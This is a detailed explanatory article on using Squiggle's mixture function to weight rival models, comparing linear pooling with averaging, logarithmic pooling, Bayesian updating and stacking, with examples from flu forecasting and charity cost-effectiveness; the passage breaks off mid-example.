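# Mixture distributions for model uncertainty: weighting rival models in Squiggle

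## What does Squiggle's mixture function do, and how does it differ from averaging?

Squiggle is a free, open-source programming language for making estimates, developed by the nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). It can store a quantity as a probability distribution instead of a single number, so `5 to 10` stands for a quantity the writer is 90% sure lies between 5 and 10. According to QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)*, the language is mainly for estimation where data is scarce and people must judge most of the inputs by intuition. Another possible use is to express the results of different computational models in a common format. Squiggle does no Bayesian inference, according to its *Introduction*, so it doesn't work out from data which of two models deserves more trust. The user decides how much weight to give each model, and the function `mixture`, or `mx` for short,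 uses those weights to combine the models' distributions into one.

### Parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster has two models of how many years will pass before some event. Model A extends a past trend and gives `normal(5, 1)`, a bell curve centred on 5 years with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 year. Model B adds an obstacle that would break the trend, and gives `normal(15, 2)`. Each curve is its model's predictive distribution, meaning how the model spreads probability over the possible values. The forecaster thinks A is somewhat more likely to be the right model to use, and assigns 60% to A and 40% to B.

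The width of each curve comes from parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model, such as the slope of the trend in A. Squiggle users can express this by writing a distribution in place of a number, as in `normal(4 to 6, 1)`. Model uncertainty, or structural uncertainty, is about whether the trend is the right thing to extend, and estimating the slope more carefully doesn't reduce it. Under model A, the chance that the event takes more than 10 years is about one in 3.5 million. That figure is correct for model A but a very bad answer to the forecaster's question, because the forecaster also thinks there is a 40% chance that A is the wrong model.

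### The syntax and the formula

In Squiggle the forecaster's position takes three lines:

```
a = normal(5, 1)
b = normal(15, 2)
mx(a, b, [0.6, 0.4])
```

The result is a new distribution with A and B as its components. PreliZ, a Python library for working with distributions, has the general formula in its documentation:

f(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is the density of component i at x (the height of its curve), and wᵢ is its weight. So the mixture's height at each x is 0.6 times the height of A plus 0.4 times the height of B. Each curve stays in place but shrinks in proportion to its weight. The mixture therefore has two humps, with 60% of the probability around 5 years and 40% around 15. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool when the components are people's forecasts, and Bayesian model averaging when the weights come from data. One of the earliest examples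 in Squiggle's documentation was an opinion pool that combined two colleagues' estimates.

The meaning of a weight is slightly contentious, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic. A weight is most naturally read as the probability that its model is the right one. Analytica's *Mixture distribution*, a manual page for a commercial modelling program, describes this reading as only a metaphor when the components are experts, because an expert's assessment represents that person's uncertainty and so can't be correct or incorrect. This objection is weaker for models. The obstacle in model B either exists or doesn't, so 0.4 can be the probability that it does. But most models are simplifications that nobody thinks are literally true, so "right" has to mean something looser, such as "the right one to use".

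If the user gives no weights, every component counts equally, so `mx(a, b)` is a 50/50 mixture. Squiggle's *Dist* reference page states that weights "should be positive numbers that sum to 1", but version 0.10.0 divides each weight by the total, so `[0.6, 0.4]`, `[6, 4]` and `[3, 2]` all give the same mixture. QURI's *Distribution Creation* guide (2022) already described this rescaling. It suits people who think in odds, but someone who types `[0.6, 0.04]` by mistake gets a mixture that is 94% model A, with no warning. A call can take up to five components as separate arguments, and users must put more than five in a list. A component can also be a plain number, which enters the mixture as a spike at that value.

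The function used to be called "multimodal", written `mm`. Ozzie Gooen, who designed Squiggle, agreed early on that "mixture" was the more correct term, but found that people without much technical background took to "multimodal" more easily. In February 2022 the language page of Squiggle (2022) still listed `mm(a,b,c, [1,2,3])`, next to a note to change the name to "mix, or mx()". "Mixture" is the conventional term, and it is also more accurate, because "multimodal" means having several peaks and many mixtures have only one. For example, two equally weighted bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump when their centres are within two standard deviations of each other.

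### How the code builds a mixture

*Three Formats of Distributions* (Gooen, 2022) describes the three formats in which Squiggle can hold a distribution. A symbolic distribution is an equation. A sample set is a list of random draws. A point set, which Gooen at first called a "graph", is a list of coordinates along the curve. Squiggle creates sample sets by default, so it stores `normal(5, 1)` as an ordered list of numbers, most of them between 3 and 7.

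When every component is a sample set, version 0.10.0 builds the mixture draw by draw. It divides the weights by their total, then makes a list of randomly picked components, one for each draw. In the running example, each pick is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each draw takes the value at the same position in the picked component's list, so if the seventh pick is B, the seventh value of the mixture is the seventh value in B's list. Every value in the mixture therefore comes from a single model, and values from A and B are never blended.

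The rule about positions looks like a detail, but it matters whenever the models share an input. Take two models of a budget that both start from the same uncertain cost:

```
cost = 10 to 20
a = 2 * cost
b = 3 * cost
mx(a, b) / cost
```

Each draw of `a` is twice the draw of `cost` at the same position, and each draw of `b` is three times that draw. The mixture keeps these positions, so dividing it by `cost` correctly gives only 2s and 3s. If the code instead took draws from random positions in the component's list, the division would pair each value with an unrelated cost, and the results would range from about 1 to 6. Keeping positions preserves the relationship to shared inputs, but it doesn't make separate mixtures choose the same model at each position, because each call to `mx` selects models separately.

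Because the picks are random, each component's share of the draws also only roughly matches its weight. In a run of 1,000 draws, a component with a weight of 0.4 will supply about 400, give or take 15. A component with a weight of 0.05 will supply about 50, give or take 7, so the user has only a few dozen numbers from which to judge its shape.

Squiggle uses a different method for components in other formats, such as `Sym.normal(5, 1)`, which stores the exact equation. It converts each component to a point set, multiplies the heights by the component's weight, and adds the results at each x. This method, known on Squiggle's *Dist* page as pointwise addition, applies the density formula directly and avoids the noise of random picks. But a point set has no draws to match by position, so the link with shared inputs is lost. A plain number becomes a symbolic distribution, so Squiggle probably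 handles a mixture containing one this way too.

The conversion can also go wrong. An early version of Squiggle's *Known Bugs* page warns about pointwise mixtures of distributions with very different means. Its example mixes `normal(1, 1)` and `normal(100000000000, 1)` in equal parts, and the mean of the mixture differs from the average of the two means, although they should be equal. The likely cause is that a limited number of points, spread over a range of a hundred billion, cannot capture the shape of a peak only a few units wide. Means of 5 and 15 are far too close together to cause this problem, but a mixture of an ordinary loss in the thousands and a catastrophic one in the trillions might. The page separately warns that the means of sample sets can vary dramatically when numbers are large, with `5 to 50333333` as the example. In both cases, the user can check Squiggle's mean for the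 mixture against the weighted average of the components' means with one more line of code.

### Mixing compared with averaging

Averaging two weighted answers does not give their mixture, whichever of the two obvious methods a forecaster uses.

One is to average the parameters. The means give 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 and the standard deviations give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the forecaster writes `normal(9, 1.4)`. The other is to average the draws by writing `0.6*a + 0.4*b`, in which case Squiggle multiplies and adds the values at each position. The mean is again 9. For independent draws the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1, and the result is `normal(9, 1)`. (If the draws of A and B rose and fell exactly together, this would give 1.4 as well. Averaging the parameters amounts to assuming that they do.)

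The mixture also has a mean of 9, which makes the mistake easy to miss. Its spread is another matter. With μ for the overall mean, and μᵢ and σᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of component i, the variance of a mixture is

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the within-model variance, the average of the models' own variances: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. The right-hand sum is the between-model variance, which measures how far the models' means lie from the overall mean: 0.6 × (5 − 9)² + 0.4 × (15 − 9)² = 24. The total variance is 26.2, which gives a standard deviation of 5.1. Averaging discards the between-model variance, which is more than nine tenths of the total.

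| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Under 8 years | 8 to 12 years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, `mx(a, b, [0.6, 0.4])` | 9 | 6 | 5.1 | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| Averaged parameters, `normal(9, 1.4)` | 9 | 9 | 1.4 | 24% | 75% | 2% |
| Averaged draws, `0.6*a + 0.4*b` | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |

Averaging distorts the forecast most in the range from 8 to 12 years. Model A gives that range a chance of about 0.1% and model B about 7%, but the two averages give it 75% and 84%. In effect, averaging creates a third model, in which the event comes in about nine years, and the forecaster had no reason to believe in it. The averaged draws are also no more spread out than those from model A, the narrower of the two original models, even though the models disagree by ten years.

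Averaging is enough for someone who needs only the expected number of years, say to budget for a cost that is the same every year. But it would badly mislead someone who needs eight years to prepare, because the mixture gives a 60% chance that the event arrives too early, while the averages give 24% or 16%.

Averaging is appropriate when several noisy measurements are of the same quantity. Suppose a person steps on two bathroom scales, which show 70 kg and 71 kg, and each scale has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The average is 70.5 kg, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 kg because the errors partly cancel. A 50/50 mixture of the two readings would have a standard deviation of 1.1 kg, which is too wide because a mixture assumes that only one scale is right, when both are sound. If the scales showed 50 kg and 71 kg, though, one of them would be broken, and until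 the person found out which, a mixture would describe the situation better than an average of 60.5 kg.

Averaging makes sense when each source is roughly right and off by its own random error, while mixing makes sense when at most one source rests on the right assumptions. The obstacle in model B might also exist but slow the trend only a little, which would make nine years a reasonable answer. Even then, the forecaster would do better to add that story as a third model with its own weight than to average A and B.

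### A chance of zero, and the just-in-case distribution

Rival models are not the only reason to reach for `mx`. The 2022 guide from QURI describes two special uses, and one of them is for quantities that may turn out to be exactly zero. Its example is the time someone will spend on a project. If the project goes ahead it will take `5 to 20` hours, but there is only an 80% chance that it does:

```
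mx(5 to 20, 0, [0.8, 0.2])
```

Multiplying instead, as `0.8 * (5 to 20)`, gives the same mean of about 8.7 hours. But the product describes a project that certainly happens and takes 4 to 16 hours, with no chance of zero. Multiplying by 0.8 is the same as taking a weighted average of the two models, where the second model is "nothing happens" and contributes zero hours.

The other use is to guard against model uncertainty that the forecaster can't spell out. Some users of Foretold, an earlier forecasting platform that Gooen worked on, mixed their main guess with a very wide distribution, given a very low weight, in case they were badly wrong. The guide calls this a "just-in-case distribution". In its example, the main forecast is `3 to 30`, with a 5% chance of being completely wrong, and the wide distribution is `-100 to 200`.

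That last expression no longer works. In 2022, `to` produced a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve that allows only positive values) when both numbers were above zero, and a normal one otherwise. It now always produces a lognormal and rejects values of 0 or less. The current way to write the example is

```
mx(3 to 30, normal({p5: -100, p95: 200}), [0.95, 0.05])
```

where `p5` and `p95` are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The safeguard barely touches the middle of the forecast: the median goes from 9.5 to 9.6. The standard deviation goes from about 10 to about 24. Most of the change is far out in the tail, where the chance of a value above 100 rises from roughly 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 67. (The combined curve has one peak, incidentally, so "multimodal" would have been the wrong word for it.)

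The 5% weight and the width of the wide distribution are both guesses, and some of the results depend heavily on them. If the forecaster doubles the wide distribution's standard deviation, the mixture's standard deviation rises from 24 to about 43, while the median hardly moves. Adding the wide distribution also shifts the mean from 12 to 14, but only because it is centred at 50. A median or a 90% interval from such a mixture is therefore fairly safe to use. An expected value is less reliable, particularly where large outcomes dominate the calculation.

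The example also puts about a 1.5% chance on values below zero, which makes no sense for a number of years or hours. A forecaster can fix this by cutting the wide component off at zero with `truncateLeft`, or by replacing it with a wide lognormal such as `0.5 to 500`.

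## Where should the weights come from, and when should they change?

In the running example, the forecaster assigned 60% to model A and 40% to model B by judgement alone. The meaning of such weights, and the reasons to change them, depend on the rule that turns them into a forecast.

### The linear opinion pool

`mx` uses the linear opinion pool, which is still the usual choice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, traces this rule back at least to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961.

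The main attraction of a mixture is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the weights and the probability each model gives to that event. Model A puts the chance that the event comes within eight years at 99.9%, and model B puts it at 0.02%. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture puts it at 0.6 × 99.9% + 0.4 × 0.02%, or about 60%. A forecaster who needs only that number can take one percentage from each model and ignore the rest of each curve.

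The pool also tends to be too wide. Forecasts are calibrated if events with a forecast chance of 30% happen 30% of the time, and 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events is not calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan extended this result in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) to forecasts of any numerical quantity, and proved that such a pool is too spread out.

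Suppose a project's cost overrun is the sum of its labour and materials overruns, each independently distributed as `normal(0, 1)`. One estimator has seen the labour bill and the other has seen the materials bill. Each adds the overrun they know to a `normal(0, 1)` for the one they don't, so each is perfectly calibrated. But in an equal mixture of their forecasts, the 50% interval contains the true overrun 75% of the time, and the 90% interval contains it 99% of the time. These intervals are too wide because mixing the forecasts treats the estimators' disagreement as doubt about who is right, when both are right and each lacks what the other knows. Adding the two known overruns would give the exact total.

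Rival models are different because each model's curve leaves out the chance that the model is the wrong one to use. If that chance is 40% for model A, then A's curve is overconfident, and mixing adds the missing uncertainty. Gneiting and Ranjan similarly explain that the linear pool works well in practice because real forecasts are often too narrow and benefit from some extra width. But pooling adds width only to the extent that the forecasts disagree. *Forecast combinations* warns that a pool of overconfident experts with similar views may stay overconfident.

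### Two other ways to pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of adding them. It raises each component's density to the power of its weight, takes the product and rescales it to total one:

f(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …

Pooling bell curves this way gives another bell curve. Its precision, which is one divided by the variance, is the weighted average of the models' precisions: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, so the standard deviation is 1.2. The mean is also weighted towards the more precise model, (0.6 × 1 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 15) / 0.7 = 6.4, so the pool is about `normal(6.4, 1.2)`. Because the pool multiplies the models' densities, it favours values that neither model makes very unlikely. If either model gives a value zero probability, the pool does too.

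Quantile averaging, or Vincent averaging, averages the models' values instead of their probabilities. It takes the weighted average of the medians, then of the 95th percentiles, and so on for every percentile. The medians of 5 and 15 give 9, and the 95th percentiles of 6.6 and 18.3 give 11.3. For normal distributions, this is the same as averaging the means and standard deviations, so the result is again `normal(9, 1.4)`.

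| | Under 8 years | 8 to 12 years | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (`mx`) | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91% | 9% | about 1 in 600,000 |
| Quantile average | 24% | 75% | 2% |

The logarithmic pool almost eliminates model B's forecast, even though B has a weight of 40%. Unlike the linear pool, it also gives different answers depending on whether the forecaster pools whole distributions or single probabilities. The pooled curve gives a 91% chance that the event comes within eight years, but applying the same rule directly to the two models' probabilities, 99.9% and 0.02%, gives 65%.

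Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the choice between linear pooling and quantile averaging should depend on what the disagreement between models represents. Quantile averaging suits models that are noisy versions of one true distribution, as with the bathroom scales, while linear pooling suits models that describe alternative possible futures.

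A 2022 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned a similar choice, how to combine estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Changing the type of average moved the headline figure from almost 10% to 1.6%. The lower figure came from the geometric mean of the odds, which is what the logarithmic pool becomes for a yes-or-no question. One participant tested this method on a game in which a player wins by getting heads on two coins. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time. The player has no idea which, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic average of these chances is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

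Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The bet earns $5 on average if the chance of winning is 25%, and loses $11 on average if it is 9%. A player who takes the bet many times, with a new second coin each time, will win a quarter of the bets and make money. The arithmetic average is correct because exactly one description of the second coin is true, and the player is unsure which. Model B's obstacle is the same kind of unknown. Even a defender of the geometric mean in that debate made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, though he or she preferred it for pooling people's all-things-considered opinions.

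### A test on flu forecasts

Epidemic forecasters have tested some of these rules against real outcomes. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of weekly US flu hospitalisations from 42 models built by 25 teams, using equal weights. The forecasts cover 53 weekly dates over two seasons, 54 locations, and horizons of one to four weeks. The researchers graded the results with the weighted interval score, which penalises intervals both for being wide and for missing the outcome.

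| | Improvement in score over a naive baseline | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 27% | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the quantiles | 20% | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of the quantiles | 16% | 46% | 78% |

The linear pool won partly because the individual models' intervals were too narrow. Among the ten models that forecast for at least 80% of the period, the 95% intervals contained the outcome between 45% and 92% of the time, so the pool's extra width helped. It helped most in the 2022–23 season, which had an unusually large peak at an unusual time. The quantile methods did better in the milder season, and Shandross and colleagues expect the linear pool's wide intervals to do harm in many other short-term settings. Three individual models also scored better than the linear pool, the best by 33%. The comparison did not include a logarithmic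 pool.

Someone with a one-off question can't run such a test and has to rely on what the models represent. The organisers of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did this for their long-range projections. They believed their models represented different hypotheses about the world, so they chose a linear pool with the highest and lowest values trimmed. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* reports that this ensemble consistently outperformed the models in it.

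Forecasters with a long record can learn the weights from it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of combining language models' forecasts, does this for both linear pooling and pooling of log odds. Without a record, equal weights are a reasonable starting point, and Howerton and colleagues call them surprisingly robust in many applications. But equal weights depend on how the forecaster lists the models. If a forecaster splits the trend model into two near-identical versions and writes `mx(a1, a2, b)`, the trend gets two thirds of the weight without any new reason to believe in it.

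### Updating the weights

Suppose seven years pass and the event has not happened. Model A gave this only a 2.3% chance, and model B thought it almost certain, so the forecaster should now trust A much less. Bayesian model averaging makes this precise. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the formula, in which Δ is the quantity of interest, y is the data and Mₖ is model k:

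p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) p(Mₖ | y)

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The top line is a mixture, and the bottom line gives its weights. Each model's new weight is its old weight times the probability it assigned to the data, divided by the sum of these products. The product is 0.6 × 0.023 = 0.014 for A and 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 for B, so A's new weight is 0.014 / 0.414, or about 3%. A's weight falls unevenly. It is still 56% after four years and 43% after five, then drops to 19% after six.

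Squiggle has no general machinery for Bayesian inference, but it can make this particular update by cutting the finished mixture off at 7:

```
truncateLeft(mx(a, b, [0.6, 0.4]), 7)
```

Out of 1,000 draws, about 600 come from A, and only about 14 of those are above 7. Nearly all of the 400 draws from B are above 7. The draws above 7 are therefore about 3% from A and 97% from B, as Bayes' rule requires.

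A version that looks just as reasonable goes badly wrong:

```
mx(truncateLeft(a, 7), truncateLeft(b, 7), [0.6, 0.4])
```

Each model now correctly excludes the first seven years, but A keeps its old weight of 60%. Under A, an event that hasn't happened by then is likely to happen almost immediately, so the forecast gives it a 56% chance of happening in the next year instead of the correct 3%.

The main defect of the linear pool is that, if the weights stay fixed, pooling and then updating gives a different answer from updating and then pooling. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order, because updating multiplies every model's density by the same factor, and that factor passes through the weighted product unchanged when the weights sum to one. Someone who treats the linear pool's weights as probabilities can easily avoid the defect, because those probabilities should be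 updated too. The defect is harder to deal with when the weights represent something like experts' general reputations, since there is no obvious reason to revise those after one piece of news.

Truncation works only when the news is about the quantity itself. For other news, the forecaster can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the news under that model. If a new experiment gives a result that was 20% likely under A and 60% likely under B, the new weights are `[0.6 * 0.2, 0.4 * 0.6]`, which `mx` rescales to one third and two thirds. If the result also changes the expected timing within a model, that model's curve needs revising too.

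These updates can be more fragile than they look. A's fall to 3% depends on its thin upper tail, which the forecaster may have chosen with little thought. If A had been `normal(5, 2)`, its weight after seven years would be 19%. Yao and colleagues describe a similar problem with the ranges that statisticians assign to a model's unknown parameters before seeing data. If a parameter almost certainly lies between −1 and 1, starting ranges with scales of 10 and 100 lead to practically the same estimate, but the wider range divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten. *Meta-Uncertainty in Bayesian Model Comparison* (Schmitt, Radev and Bürkner, 2023) adds that model probabilities based on limited data are themselves uncertain, and could be quite different if the same study were repeated.

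### When every listed model is wrong

Bayes' rule divides 100% among the models on the list, however badly they all fit the data. If none of them is true, the weight tends to concentrate on the least bad one as data accumulate, so the forecaster can become almost certain of a wrong model. Yao and colleagues demonstrate this with data from `normal(3.4, 1)` and eight candidate models, `normal(1, 1)`, `normal(2, 1)` and so on up to `normal(8, 1)`. If the observations average 3.4, each one multiplies the odds of the closest candidate, `normal(3, 1)`, against `normal(4, 1)` by about 1.1 on average. Starting from even odds, that gives 150 to 1 after 50 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 100.

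Stacking, the method that Yao and colleagues recommend instead, chooses the weights that make the mixture predict best. It leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and checks how much density the mixture puts on the missing value. The weights are those that maximise the average logarithm of that density:

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. In the example, stacking settles on a combination of candidates and predicts better than Bayesian averaging except in very small samples. It is also immune to padding of the list. When Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of `normal(4, 1)`, the copies drew Bayesian weight towards that model and made its predictions worse, while the stacked forecast stayed essentially the same.

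Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a less clear-cut result in a newer test, *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*. They had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks: predicting American counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties to learn from and 10 held back for testing. Bayesian averaging put 100%, 100% and 99.8% of the weight on a single program. Stacking split the weight, for example 59% to 41% on floods, and in the hurricane task it gave practically none to the program that Bayesian averaging had chosen. Stacking better reflected how many programs were still plausible, but the two methods predicted the held-back counties about equally well.

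Stacking chooses the weights that give the best combined forecast, so a model's weight is not the probability that the model is right. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) distinguishes this kind of forecast combination from model averaging, which estimates how probable each model is. A good model can get a stacking weight near zero because another model already makes similar predictions. Stacking also requires past outcomes, so it can't set weights for a single unprecedented event.

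### A weight for the models nobody listed

What such a forecaster can do is add a catch-all component, such as the just-in-case distribution, for the chance that every listed model is wrong. Here it gets 5% and spreads its probability evenly over the next 100 years:

```
mx(a, b, uniform(0, 100), [0.57, 0.38, 0.05])
```

With only A and B, the chance that the event takes more than 25 years is about one in nine million. Adding the catch-all raises it to nearly 4%. The catch-all also lets Bayes' rule move weight away from the listed models when they all fit the evidence badly. If the event still hasn't happened, the catch-all's share rises from 5% to 11% after seven years and to 94% after twenty. Without it, model B would hold practically all the weight at year twenty, even though the chance of so long a wait under B was only 0.6%.

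No formula supplies the 5%. If the forecaster had started with 1%, the catch-all's weight would be 2% after seven years and 76% after twenty. The initial guess therefore matters less once the listed models have clearly failed, but before that it almost entirely determines the forecast's probabilities for extreme outcomes.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for very small risks. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound (not model A this time), and the overall probability is

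P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

This is a two-component mixture, with a catch-all for the case where the argument fails. In the paper's example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. About 99.9% of it comes from the catch-all, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

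If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower, so nearly any other value would raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also admit that P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If that risk were also one in a billion, allowing for a flaw would not change the estimate.

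There is at least some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000. The study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest splitting the question into whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct, then multiplying the three probabilities. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems, but not for the orbits of electrons.

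## How are mixtures used in cost-effectiveness estimates?

A cost-effectiveness estimate compares the good that a project does with what it costs, for example in dollars per death averted. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes such estimates as spreadsheets of single numbers, and several people have rebuilt them in Squiggle, replacing the numbers with ranges. One remake covers the malaria nets that the Against Malaria Foundation distributes in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its mean is $6,980 per death averted, compared with GiveWell's $7,759. The remake keeps GiveWell's structure, so its distribution reflects only parameter uncertainty.

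Mixtures did come up when readers discussed this remake. A modeller can allow for the possibility that somebody else would have paid for the nets by scaling the benefit down, say by multiplying it by `0.8 to 0.95`. One commenter pointed out that the donation might also have no effect at all, and suggested `mixture([benefit, 0], [p, 1-p])`, where p is the chance that it has an effect. This mixes two scenarios inside one model. The estimate should then be in deaths averted per dollar, because the cost per death averted is infinite if the donation averts no deaths.

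Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, mixes scenarios in a similar way in its cross-cause model. This 2023 program compares charities that help people, help animals or work to prevent human extinction. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, the program records no benefit in about 30% of its runs. But the organisation warns that the program doesn't handle model uncertainty, so the range of its results may be too narrow.

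### Mixing rival models of animal welfare

Rethink Priorities mixed rival models in an earlier project comparing the welfare of different species. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, expressed here as a fraction of a human's. Suppose a chicken's range is 0.1, and moving it from a cage to a cage-free barn improves its life by a quarter of the negative half of that range. Each year in the barn is then worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 years of healthy human life.

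Nobody can measure a welfare range directly, so the researchers reviewed the literature for traits that might indicate one, such as how an animal learns or navigates. Their program simulates each animal 10,000 times, deciding at random whether it has each trait. If the reviewers judged a trait "likely yes", the program gives it to the animal with a probability between 75% and 100%. Each model then uses its own formula to turn the traits into a score. One adds them up, and another cubes the total. The program divides the score by a human's and multiplies the result by the probability that the animal is sentient.

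In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy describes a mixture that gives eight such models equal probabilities of being correct. A second mixture adds a ninth model, in which welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, and gives each model a probability of one ninth.

| | Mean, eight models | Median, eight models | 90% interval, eight models | Neuron count alone | Median, nine models | 90% interval, nine models |
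|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.548 | 0.565 | 0.199 to 1.069 | 0.005 | 0.512 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.086 to 0.892 | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.002 to 0.856 |
| Shrimp | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.001 to 1.222 | 0.000001 | 0.029 | 0.000 to 1.095 |

The ninth model, the neuron count, hardly moves the medians for pigs and chickens, but it determines the bottom of their intervals. It has 11% of the weight, and its estimates are lower than nearly all of those from the other eight, so the 5th percentile of the mixture comes from it. The top of the pig interval also comes from one model, the "undiluted experience" model, which assumes that animals with less cognitive ability may feel things more intensely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that an interval from 0.005 to 1.031 supports no conclusion. The separate models are more informative. For example, one that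 favours complex minds still puts pigs between 0.23 and 0.49.

Equal weights favour the approach based on a review of traits. All eight original models draw on that review, so it gets eight ninths of the weight and neuron counts get one ninth. Rethink Priorities also left out four models, in effect giving them a weight of zero, including one that could look biased towards animals and one with too much missing data. The organisation calls its figures placeholders, though it thinks they are the best available.

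The project also used Squigglepy, Rethink Priorities' Python counterpart to Squiggle, to build an equal-weight opinion pool from three researchers' views on which animals are sentient. The pooled distribution had three humps, and the team updated it on behavioural evidence in five ways. Duffy reports that they used the result they found most reliable instead of mixing all five, because none resembled a standard curve. But a mixture doesn't need standard curves. The program had stored 10,000 values for each result and could have sampled from those directly, as `mx` does with sample sets.

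### When one model supplies nearly all the mean

Suppose a forecaster gives 95% weight to a model in which a project does about 1 unit of good per dollar, and 5% to a model in which it does about 1,000. The mean of the mixture is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51, and 98% of that comes from the model the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. The median stays near 1. If the second model's weight were 1%, the mean would be about 11, so the mean depends almost entirely on a weight that the forecaster can barely justify.

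The same effect is milder in the shrimp figures. In the eight-model mixture, the mean for shrimp is 4.7 times the median, while for chickens the two are equal. Using means instead of medians therefore makes a comparison between a shrimp charity and a chicken charity 4.7 times as favourable to shrimp. One of the project's researchers recommended the median as a quick correction, though not a rigorous one. The high means came partly from the undiluted experience model, and the team doubted both that model's formula and the method as a whole.

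That is a reasonable argument for distrusting the mean, but the median is also flawed, because it would still be near 1 if the optimistic model's estimate were a million units instead of 1,000. If the 5% weight is right and the aim is to do the most good on average, 51 is the correct figure. The forecaster should at least report each model's mean and weight next to the combined result, so that readers can substitute their own weights.

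Rare components also make simulated means unstable. In the cross-cause model, Rethink Priorities found that estimates for work on extinction risk swung between positive and negative even with 150,000 draws, and stabilized only after billions. In Squiggle, more than a third of 1,000-draw runs will include no draws from a component with a weight of 0.1%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by calculating each component's mean separately and then taking the weighted average.

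GiveWell makes sceptical adjustments to key inputs instead of simulating its uncertainty. Critics had urged it to simulate, partly because of the optimizer's curse: whoever picks the project with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell replies that its adjustments already deal with most of this problem. It also promises to make them more consistent and to check more routinely how far the result moves when an input changes.

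### Karnofsky's rule for models that may be badly wrong

GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed a rule under which a wild estimate counts for little. In the framework of Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, model i gives an action an expected value of eᵢ. The person using it then asks what the model would give if somebody smarter and better informed corrected it. The answer is a distribution centred on eᵢ, with a standard deviation of uᵢ that grows with distrust of the model. If these distributions are normal and independent, the combined estimate is

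Σ (eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ (1 / uᵢ²)

If one model gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, and another gives 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a combined estimate of 1.001, so the optimistic model has almost no influence.

The rule takes the geometric mean of the models' densities, so it is a logarithmic pool with equal weights rather than a mixture. Distrusting a model widens its curve instead of reducing its weight as it would in a mixture.

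Karnofsky tried the rule on an imaginary investor, Alice, whose friend wants $1,000 for a smartphone start-up. In Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014), Alice has three ways to estimate what her stake will be worth in five years:

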